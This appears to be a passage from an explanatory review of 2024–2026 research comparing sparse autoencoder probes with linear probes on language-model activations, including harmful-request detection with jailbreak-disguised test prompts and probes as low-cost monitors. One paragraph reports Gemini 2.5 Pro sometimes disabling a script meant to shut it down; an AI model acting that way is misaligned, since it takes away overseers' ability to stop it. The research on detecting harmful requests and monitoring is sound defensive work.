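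The features also exposed problems in the datasets. The best single feature for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's had an AUROC of about 0.80, but it only detected whether the text ended with a full stop. On a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature often seemed more accurate than the labels. To check, the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences. Where the vote disagreed with the original label, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than the full probes did. The vote was an imperfect standard because it depended on the wording of the question.

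Kantamneni and Engels concluded in a post that sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes were a useful addition to existing tools. They retitled the post after a test on 113 datasets in early 2025 failed to reproduce the advantage they had reported for SAE probes.

### What was still untested at the end of 2024

Anthropic's study covered one kind of harmful prompt, and the sprint covered one layer of one model. Neither included the strongest obvious baseline, an attention probe on raw activations. The omission mattered because the SAE probes' lead in Anthropic's study depended on taking the maximum over tokens, and a plain probe might gain as much from a better way of combining tokens. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that learned token weights could improve both kinds of classifier.

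The shifts were also mostly artificial. Translating a prompt or encoding it in base64 changes its form but not its meaning, whereas a deployed classifier also has to handle new topics, long conversations and people trying to avoid detection. The label errors in the sprint's main noise test were random, while human raters tend to repeat the same mistakes, such as preferring confident answers. If an SAE has a feature for confidence, an SAE probe could easily learn that mistake.

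## The test on 113 classification datasets, early 2025

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues published a much larger version of their two-week sprint and reversed its conclusion. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets. They expected SAE probes to lose when good training data were plentiful, but to help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data. They found no consistent advantage for SAE probes, even in the conditions where they had expected one.

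### Datasets and classifiers

Each of the 113 datasets consists of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. The questions range from ones that are easy for a language model, such as whether the text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The texts were between 5 and 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets averaged 1,945 examples.

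Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. The researchers repeated the core tests on layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five baseline classifiers on the last token's activation:

- logistic regression with a penalty on large weights
- logistic regression on at most 100 principal components, the directions in which activations vary most
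- nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees
- a neural network with one to three small hidden layers

Each baseline had ten settings to choose from. The SAE probes used only logistic regression, with an L1 penalty, on k = 16 or k = 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features. In preliminary tests, dictionary size made little difference, but SAEs with more active features per token gave better probes, so the researchers used the least sparse SAE of each size. They based this choice on test scores, which would have favoured the SAE probes, and acknowledged that this was a slight leak.

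Kantamneni and colleagues picked features by their difference in means between the classes, which may have hurt the smaller probes. A feature with large values can have a large difference in means even if it separates the classes badly. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), which reused the method, reports that Kantamneni and colleagues got better results for k below 32 when they normalised the features first. For larger k, the method worked well enough without normalisation.

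### The quiver of arrows

With so many classifiers and datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. The researchers therefore asked a more practical question: would someone who already has the baselines do better with SAE probes as an extra option? They called the procedure the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow. For each dataset, it works as follows:

1. Train all the baselines.
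2. Choose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training.
3. Measure the chosen classifier's AUROC on separate test data.
4. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Subtract the first test AUROC from the second.

A positive difference means that SAE probes helped. The difference can also be negative, as in this invented example:

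| Classifier | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe, k = 16 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| SAE probe, k = 128 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Without SAE probes, we would choose logistic regression and score 0.89 on the test data. With them, we would choose the larger SAE probe and score 0.88, which is 0.01 lower. Someone who looked at the test scores first would report that another SAE probe scored highest, at 0.90, but we could not have known in advance to choose it.

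This had happened to the researchers themselves. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that SAE probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose methods by validation score instead of by best test score, they could no longer reliably tell which method would be better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance.

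The procedure can also put SAE probes at a disadvantage, because adding several at once makes it more likely that one will do well on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged this but said it did not explain their results, because SAE probes also lost in a direct comparison of test scores.

### Results in standard and difficult conditions

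With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Average test AUROC fell slightly when SAE probes were available. Adding SAE probes also brought no significant gain on Llama-3.1-8B, although they did clearly better on a few datasets.

The researchers then tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | How they compared |
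|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets unlike the training data | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

They dropped the quiver for the last two conditions because it relies on validation data that resemble the test data. If the validation labels are wrong too, or the test texts are in another language, a good validation score doesn't help much in choosing a method.

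SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any training size or class balance, even though the procedure chose them on up to about 40 datasets at some settings. Logistic regression did better on average with noisy labels and on shifted data. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern with limited data, imbalanced classes and noisy labels, but the researchers did not repeat the shifted-data tests on it.

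With only a handful of training examples, most classifiers get a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The results for the smallest training sets therefore mostly show the effect of choosing an SAE probe whenever validation scores are tied. Choosing logistic regression in those cases would have avoided any loss in performance.

The most surprising result is for label noise. In the sprint, SAE probes gained on logistic regression as noise increased, but in the full study they struggled more as it increased. For this test, the full study used a dictionary of 16,000 features instead of a million, a different penalty, and nearly twice as many datasets. It isn't clear which change reversed the result.

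The tests with little data also leave out a case that matters for safety, in which someone monitoring an AI system for rare misbehaviour might have three examples of it and thousands of normal behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that earlier studies either shrank both classes together or kept positives at 5% or more of the data. They trained spam detectors on 1 to 10 positive examples and 1,750 negatives. Average AUROC for the five best types of probe was 0.045 higher than when they used equally few negatives. This shows that the extra negatives help, but not that they help SAE probes more than other probes.

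Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether newer SAEs were better for probing, comparing eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They also reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity, so reconstruction error seems to be a poor guide to how well SAE features work in a probe.

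### The "living room" feature

The researchers looked more closely at why SAE probes did badly on shifted data. In one task, they trained a classifier to detect the phrase "living room" in English texts and tested it on French texts.

One possible explanation was that the probe had picked up irrelevant features that happened to match the training labels. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the eight features with the largest differences in means, then had OpenAI's o1 rank the descriptions by relevance. Using only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised AUROC on the French texts by 0.024. This also raised AUROC by 0.052 on a task about questions and answers, but did not help on a task about politicians. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

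o1's ranking was also unreliable. The feature it ranked last, described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments", had the highest AUROC of the eight on French texts, at 0.648. Either the description was wrong or the test set was unusual in some way.

The better explanation was that the right feature did not work in French. The top-ranked feature, described as mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. To see how large this drop is, suppose the feature could only be on or off. Then:

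AUROC = 0.5 + (share of positives where it is on − share of negatives where it is on) / 2

An AUROC of 0.99 requires a gap of 98 percentage points between the two shares, and 0.64 requires a gap of 28. These gaps are approximate because real features have graded strengths.

The researchers then had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it wasn't active on the French one at all. Whatever signal remained in the French texts probably came from something other than the phrase.

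The probe relied on a feature with a clear and relevant meaning, not an accidental pattern, but the feature was narrower than its description suggested. A person reading "mentions of living rooms" would have had no reason to expect problems with French text. This weakens the argument that readable features make a classifier's behavior on new data easier to predict.

### Pooling over tokens

Anthropic's 2024 study had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know why they had found none. The single dataset Anthropic used may be one of the few where SAE probes win, or the baseline in its study may have been too weak.

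Anthropic had taken the maximum over tokens for each SAE feature and for each entry of the raw activations. This makes much less sense for raw activations, because the result may combine entries from different tokens, and individual entries usually have no meaning of their own.

An attention probe is a better way to use all the tokens. It learns two vectors, q and v. If xₜ is the activation at token t, then:

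aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ)

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. The vector v scores each token as a plain linear probe does. For example, suppose v · xₜ is −1, 4 and −1 for the tokens of a three-token text, so only the middle token shows the concept. A last-token probe gives −1, and averaging the scores gives 0.67. If q · xₜ is 0, 3 and 0, the weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, and the attention probe gives about 3.5.

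The researchers ran three comparisons on a random selection of datasets:

| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

The last row compares the option with the best validation score on each side. The paper reports 60 datasets, but its table of individual results lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five datasets. This is good evidence that a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage, but the exact rates are uncertain.

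The individual scores varied. The middle column below gives the score of whichever of four pooled SAE probes did best on the test data, which slightly overstates their performance.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, last token | Best pooled SAE probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
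| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Neither entailed nor contradicted | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

On the first three datasets, most of the SAE probe's lead over logistic regression came from reading more than one token, since the attention probe, which also does this, matched or beat the SAE probe. On the medical texts, the SAE probe kept a lead. On the last dataset, where the task is to identify how two sentences relate, pooling SAE features did badly and reading only the last token was enough.

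### A positive result from the same month

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same family of models and SAEs. They tested mainly safety-related tasks, including jailbreak detection and toxic language in several languages. They used the whole dictionary instead of selecting a few features. They summed each feature's strength over all tokens, replaced the sum with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise, and trained logistic regression on the results.

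On multilingual toxicity, this gave F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw activations. Small sets of SAE features chosen by difference in means scored 0.75 to 0.80. Classifiers trained on English and tested on other languages scored 15% to 20% lower than those trained on the test language. In another comparison, averaged over languages, layers and models, the small sets did better than the full dictionary, whose results varied a lot.

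The main weakness is that the baseline probe on raw activations used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used them all. Kantamneni and colleagues raised this objection, and their own pooling results show how much it can matter. They also found that turning features into ones and zeros made their pooled SAE probes worse. But they used maximum values and 128 features, not sums and the full dictionary, so they did not test the method that had worked. Gallifant and colleagues suspected that using every feature preserves a signal that a small selection loses.

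In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compared the two papers and concluded that pooling alone can't explain the disagreement, since both papers used it. Settling the matter would require the same model, data, feature selection and classifier on both sides. Until then, the positive result shows that a full dictionary can make a good classifier, but not that it beats a probe with access to the same tokens.

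### Finding errors in the datasets

SAE probes looked most useful for finding flaws in a dataset. The sprint had already shown that the best single feature for recognising ChatGPT's writing detected only a full stop at the end. In the full study, Nanda suggested checking whether ordinary logistic regression would reveal the same thing. The researchers ran their trained classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text. Most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation, so logistic regression revealed the pattern too.

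SAE features still had practical advantages. The public website Neuronpedia already has descriptions and examples for many of them, so a researcher can look up a suspicious feature quickly. An SAE probe also splits its decision into several features, whereas logistic regression mixes everything into one direction. In their post, Kantamneni and Engels doubted that the simple check would work if the accidental pattern were only the second or third most important one, but they did not test this.

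The features' descriptions could be misleading. One feature classified three sets of news articles by topic with an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently by detecting the length of the text, but its description mentioned mathematical and programming notation. Another recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, saw the punctuation result as a reason to give less credit to SAEs, but not necessarily to interpretability in general. Running a probe on other text to see what it detects is arguably also an interpretability method.

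SAEs had their clearest success on the grammar dataset. A vote of three language models differed from 25% of the original labels, while human judges had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences. "An example of these substances be tobacco", which the dataset labels as grammatical, was among the five most suspicious sentences for both logistic regression and the SAE feature. But as in the sprint, the single feature did best on the sentences where the vote differed from the labels, followed by the SAE probe with 128 features, with logistic regression well behind both.

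A likely reason is that logistic regression had learned some of the incorrect labels, while a feature the SAE had learned without labels could not adapt to them. This result was predicted in the argument for SAE probes, and the labeling errors here were real rather than made by flipping labels at random.

The advantage is limited, because across all the sentences the feature, both probes and the original labels agreed with the vote about equally often. A classifier that is only as accurate as the original labels must get one correct label wrong for every wrong label it catches, so about half of its disagreements with the labels will be false alarms. The feature caught more errors than logistic regression, so it must also have raised more false alarms. It would work well for choosing which sentences a person should check, but not for correcting labels automatically.

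### What the test could not settle

Kantamneni and colleagues described their study as only one data point in judging SAEs as a whole. They accepted that better-tuned SAE probes might beat their baselines, but thought anyone tuning SAE probes should put equal effort into the baselines. They also acknowledged that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

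A commenter on the forum post developed this last point, arguing that even an ideal SAE that recovers every feature perfectly could lose to a classifier on raw activations. This could happen if the concept in the dataset combines hundreds of the model's features, because the SAE probe may use only 16 or 128 of them. It could also happen if the model doesn't represent the concept linearly, while the classifier on raw activations pieces together a decent answer from many weakly related features. A reply conceded that the results are not very important for someone who only wants to use SAEs to discover features, but added that an SAE is much less useful in practice if it captures the model's concepts but not the ones people care about.

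The commenter also objected that the study used the same layer for every task, the one where the baselines did best, even though a concept might have a clean feature only at another layer. According to a later reply, this was a fair point and the choice somewhat favours the baselines, but it probably makes little difference. Anyone can now check this with the Python package *sae probes*, which runs the study's tests on other models and layers.

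The researchers had hoped for tests on systems whose true features are known, and *SynthSAEBench* later supplied one. Its artificial activations are sums of 16,384 known directions, so the theory behind SAEs holds by construction. None of the five SAE designs tested recovered the features cleanly, and that failure can't be due to the theory being wrong. The SAEs were deliberately limited to 4,096 features each, because a real SAE probably also has fewer features than the model it is trained on. But the benchmark scored each SAE feature as a detector on its own and did not train probes on the true features, so it doesn't show how much a perfect dictionary would help.

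## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests and its change of direction, 2025

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and released the Gemma Scope collection, which the study of 113 datasets used. On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of whether this work was useful and announced that the team would do much less of it. They had picked a task where they expected SAE probes to generalise better than a plain linear probe, but the linear probe outperformed them.

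### Why they chose harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against. Smith and colleagues therefore looked for a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability and that had an objective score and a strong simple baseline. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help people find deception in advanced models, SAEs should already make it possible to do something that is hard without them. Even a score close to the baseline's would have been encouraging if the SAEs had reached it in a clearly different way. If they failed, the task would still be a benchmark for future SAEs.

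The Google DeepMind team chose to detect harmful intent in chatbot requests, a task that also matters outside interpretability. The label depends on what the user asks for, not on whether the model refuses. A harmful request still counts as harmful if a jailbreak, a wording designed to get around refusals, makes the model comply.

The team also used jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests, to make the test data differ realistically from the training data, training on some disguises and testing on others. To create harmless requests that looked harmful, the researchers included harmful text but asked only for a harmless task, such as counting its words.

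| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |
| Disguises for harmful requests | Four, mostly role-play | Two others |
| Harmless tasks using harmful text | Counting its words, ignoring it as one item in a list | Repeating it in capitals, listing synonyms |
| Sources | One public set of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions | Other harmful requests, internal chat data, and harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake |

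Where disguises varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder.

All the probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Taking each feature's maximum over the prompt generally worked best, as in Anthropic's study of biology prompts. Using only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suspected that the model gathers information about harm at that token.

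The team also worried that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because it had trained them on the chat model's activations on general text instead of conversations. After disappointing early results, the team trained new SAEs on conversations and fine-tuned the old ones. Both approaches improved the SAE probes by about the same amount, so the team used the fine-tuned SAEs from then on. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

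### Results

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation data. Its AUROC of 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data surprised the team.

Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit even the training data, although the best feature from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the linear probe in some cases. With about 20 features, SAE probes separated familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on new ones. The team had predicted the opposite. It made little difference whether the researchers chose features by their difference in means or with an L1 penalty. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

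The SAE probes seem to have relied more on accidental patterns that hold throughout the original data but not elsewhere, which SAEs were supposed to prevent. Smith and colleagues distinguished these patterns from noise, which helps only on the exact training examples. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts like those in the training data, so neither had learned much noise, and ordinary overfitting can't explain the difference between them.

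### What the reconstructions lost

An SAE probe can fail because it uses too few features or because the SAE's dictionary is missing relevant information. To test for missing information, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which combine all the active features. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes trained on the raw activations.

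| SAE | Training data | Test data like the training data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these losses are in AUROC, as the main results are, the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.95 on the new data. It would then rank a harmless request above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on raw activations.

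An invented example shows how an SAE can lose information without hurting a probe's accuracy until the data change. Suppose harmful training requests have the activation (1, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0), where the first number reflects alarming words and the second reflects what the user wants. A difference-of-means probe learns the direction (1, 2). It gives a disguised harmful request at (0, 2) a score of 4 and a harmless request that quotes alarming text, at (1, 0), a score of 1, so it ranks them correctly. If the SAE's reconstruction drops the second number, a probe on the first number still separates the training data perfectly, but it ranks the new harmless request above the new harmful one.

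Smith and colleagues took the loss as a sign that SAEs discard information about harmful intent. The information may instead survive in a weaker form that the probe did not learn to use because it wasn't needed to classify the familiar prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the loss can't be due only to using too few features, because these probes had access to all of them. Bricken and colleagues' classifier on the unreconstructed part of the activations also suggests this.

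Fine-tuning reduced the out-of-distribution loss by only about a fifth. It may have helped SAE probes mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer features, and less by recovering missing information.

### Explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity. If it isn't, a small probe might be unable to express it even with a perfect SAE. Harmful intent may also be a fuzzy category that depends on the values of whoever writes the labels. In this test, for example, asking a chatbot to repeat a harmful text in capitals counted as harmless, which some people would dispute. But the team noted that the linear probe's success on new data would be surprising if the category were fuzzy.

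Another possibility is that the concept is simple but the dictionary is incomplete or distorted, so the probe must approximate missing directions with the ones it has. The loss on reconstructions supports this, as does a later experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which used artificial data with known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

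Accidental patterns may also have SAE features as clear as the real concept's. Limiting a probe to a few features would then not favor the right ones. This is a problem for the original argument even if SAEs improve, because a better dictionary might also represent the accidental patterns better. A person could delete the unwanted features, as in the experiment on professors and nurses, but the improvement would then come partly from their judgement.

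Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were partly right. Better training might fix an incomplete dictionary, but it wouldn't help if the model doesn't use the concept people want to detect. They also said they were now much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on shifted data.

### Cleaned data and a near-perfect score

The team had used SAEs to clean the linear probe's training data. In an early version of the test, one of the best features for separating the two classes seemed to detect question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and done worse on new data.

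SAEs therefore contributed more to the linear probe's success than it seems. How much they contributed depends on whether a simpler check would have found the same flaws. Smith and colleagues thought it might have, because Kantamneni and colleagues had used ordinary logistic regression to find a similar flaw. But Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data.

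The SAE probes were trained on the same cleaned data, so the cleaning can't explain why they did worse. It does suggest combining the methods, with SAEs for inspecting a dataset and a linear probe for detection. The SAE can come from a different model than the one the probe monitors, because the flaws are in the data.

The linear probe scored 0.999 out of a possible 1, so the best an SAE probe could do was essentially tie. The test also couldn't rank the linear probe against an attention probe if both scored close to 1. The test did show that one method was clearly worse, but finding an advantage for SAEs would require a task where linear probes make more mistakes.

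### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). SAEs also had known flaws, such as feature absorption. They had beaten proper baselines in only a few cases, mostly in narrow or contrived settings such as detecting regular expressions (patterns used to search text). The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

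The team therefore gave lower priority to understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term. It planned instead to compare models with each other, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

Smith and colleagues said it was extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws in SAEs from fixable ones, and they did not conclude that SAEs are useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They found it encouraging that Matryoshka SAEs, which make a fairly small change to the training loss, seemed to suffer much less from absorption. They wanted SAE researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and more time finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

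### How SAE researchers replied

Some of the discussion took place on X, and Marks copied it into the comments on the post. Tom McGrath, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that unsupervised learning is "the only way to actually learn something new". Nanda agreed that SAEs were still promising for finding unknown concepts. But he thought the experiment was evidence against two other hopes researchers had held, that SAEs would represent concepts crisply and that they would break activations down completely.

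Marks disagreed, because even with a perfect SAE, probes on a few features might not generalise better than ordinary probes. Marks thought the experiment tested a broader hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, so its failure should lower people's expectations of interpretability in general. Marks also didn't count the linear probe as a win for interpretability, because nobody had used its direction to understand anything.

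Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features, as the study of professors and nurses had done. But someone had since found that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected, but still thought the approach could help where nobody has data that isolate the unwanted concept.

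Nanda replied that people want to detect harmful intent, so the failure counts against SAEs as a practical tool whether the fault lies with the SAEs or with the concept. A score slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The experiment supports the claim about practical usefulness much better than it supports any conclusion about whether SAEs find the model's own concepts.

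Another commenter explained how an SAE could correctly find a model's own concept and still score lower than a linear probe. The model's concept might have a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it, while the probe is trained on the benchmark's own labels. The commenter suggested testing the methods on the model's behaviour instead, for example by predicting whether it will refuse a prompt when it has read only part of it.

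A later reply compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but often divide it in inconvenient ways. Once someone has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably work better. Marks largely agreed, but attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated. Marks saw more value in cases where it is hard to collect data that separate two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, a model may give the answer it believes, or the answer it thinks the human believes. If these answers match throughout the training data, the labels can't be used to train a probe to distinguish the two explanations. A commenter doubted this would happen often if people put as much effort into the data as they would otherwise put into interpretability.

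### Choosing methods by usefulness

On 1 December 2025, the DeepMind team explained its new approach in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. The team now thought it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging SAEs mainly on sparsity and reconstruction error, because nobody knew how a lower error affected what an SAE could do. It recommended working on a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that stands in for a safety goal.

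In arguing for trying simple methods first, the researchers cited Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they saw no need to examine its activations.

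The team recommended that people who already know what they want to study build a dataset instead of using SAEs. It acknowledged a counterexample from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that SAEs seemed better for classifiers that detect personal data, although the SAEs did worse on English-only data.

Some readers objected to the broader strategy. One argued that nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of the most important scientific breakthroughs, so asking researchers for such benefits in advance may steer them away from breakthroughs. The team accepted that undirected research might lead to bigger discoveries, but expected the field to do too much of it anyway, because many researchers enjoy it most.

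In a companion essay, Google DeepMind recommended probes as a first layer of monitoring that takes little compute, and listed SAEs among the methods for generating hypotheses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes team members' later work on probes for deployed versions of Gemini. Team members also kept using SAEs in places, and Smith and Nanda jointly supervised a project based on them.

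Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had moved away from its long-term effort to break models down fully into understandable components, and toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But unsupervised methods remain part of the company's work. Marks and Kantamneni helped develop the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, and Anthropic published early results on a new kind of SAE the following month. At Goodfire, McGrath co-wrote a paper that questions the need for a learned dictionary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can understand a model's individual neurons directly.

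## Benchmarks that compare probes with many methods, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind's test covered a single task. From January 2025, several groups published benchmarks that run many methods on the same data. Some of them use linear probes as a baseline for newer methods to beat. Researchers may also treat the direction a probe finds as the correct one and measure other methods against it.

Probes suit both roles because they take little compute and need little tuning. If a newer method can't detect a concept as well as a probe, which is only a weighted sum, people need another reason to use it. But the test's setup can also cause a gap between two methods' scores.

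### Conditions for a fair comparison

Access to labelled examples often matters most in these comparisons. Picking an SAE feature by reading its description takes no labelled examples, while training a probe may take thousands. A comparison of the two as detectors should give both the same examples, for instance by picking the SAE feature that fits those examples best.

Tuning effort matters because each extra setting tried is another chance to score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues addressed this in their "quiver of arrows" approach by choosing among methods on validation data. Their comparison with attention probes also showed that pooling over tokens can matter as much as the choice of method.

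The choice of layer can favour either probes or SAEs. A probe can use any layer, but an SAE is available only for layers where someone has trained one. The best layer for one method may also be a poor layer for the other.

Compute is the hardest condition to equalise. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. A probe needs far less compute but a new set of labels for every concept, whereas an SAE is trained once and can then be used to look up many concepts. Which is cheaper depends on the number of concepts and how much the labels cost.

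### AxBench: detection and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared a dozen methods on each of two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They used two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope features, taken from Neuronpedia, with 500 for each layer. The researchers generated the texts for a concept as follows:

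1. GPT-4o-mini decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the researchers draw instructions of that kind from a pool.
2. GPT-4o-mini answers the instructions in a way that works in the concept. These answers are the positive examples.
3. The Gemma model under study answers instructions of all three kinds without being told about the concept. These are the negative examples.
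4. For the test set only, GPT-4o-mini also writes hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. The training positives and negatives came from different models, so a classifier could succeed partly by recognising which model wrote a text. The hard negatives reduce this problem because they came from the same model as the positives. Even so, logistic regression on simple word counts, without activations, had an average AUROC of 0.914, so much of the detection task is easy.

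For detection, each method that reads activations scores every token, and the researchers pool these scores into one score for the whole text. The paper describes the pooling as a maximum in one place and a mean in another. The researchers train the linear probe on single tokens and label every token of a positive text as positive, including words unrelated to the concept.

For steering, the researchers add a multiple of a method's direction to the activations while the model answers ordinary instructions. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), how relevant it is to the instruction (r) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

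score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that is all about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. For each concept and method, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five other instructions.

The table gives averages over the four layers. In the detection task, prompting means asking a language model to rate the text, and in the steering task it means putting a written instruction about the concept before the user's request. LoReFT and LoRA are finetuning methods that train a small number of added parameters.

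| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
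| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

The methods rank very differently on the two tasks. Simple directions perform best at detection, where the top three methods do not differ significantly. Prompting performs best at steering, followed by finetuning, with difference of means far behind.

The linear probe and the difference of means were almost equally good at detection, but the difference of means was more than twice as good at steering. Marks and Tegmark had found the same pattern with directions for truth. The probe also steered worse than the SAE features, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a direction will steer the model well.

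### How the SAE features were chosen

SAEs scored poorly at detection mostly because of how Wu and colleagues first chose the features. Each concept was the description of a particular feature, and they used that feature as the detector. If the description was wrong or too broad, the feature missed texts that fitted the description. Kantamneni and colleagues had already found that some descriptions were badly misleading.

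In a second version, the researchers gave the SAE the same 144 labelled examples as the other methods. They calculated every feature's AUROC on these examples and kept the best feature. Average test AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to the difference of means. The remaining gap of 0.025 was between one SAE feature and a direction fitted freely to the labels. A probe on several SAE features might have narrowed it further, but the benchmark didn't include one.

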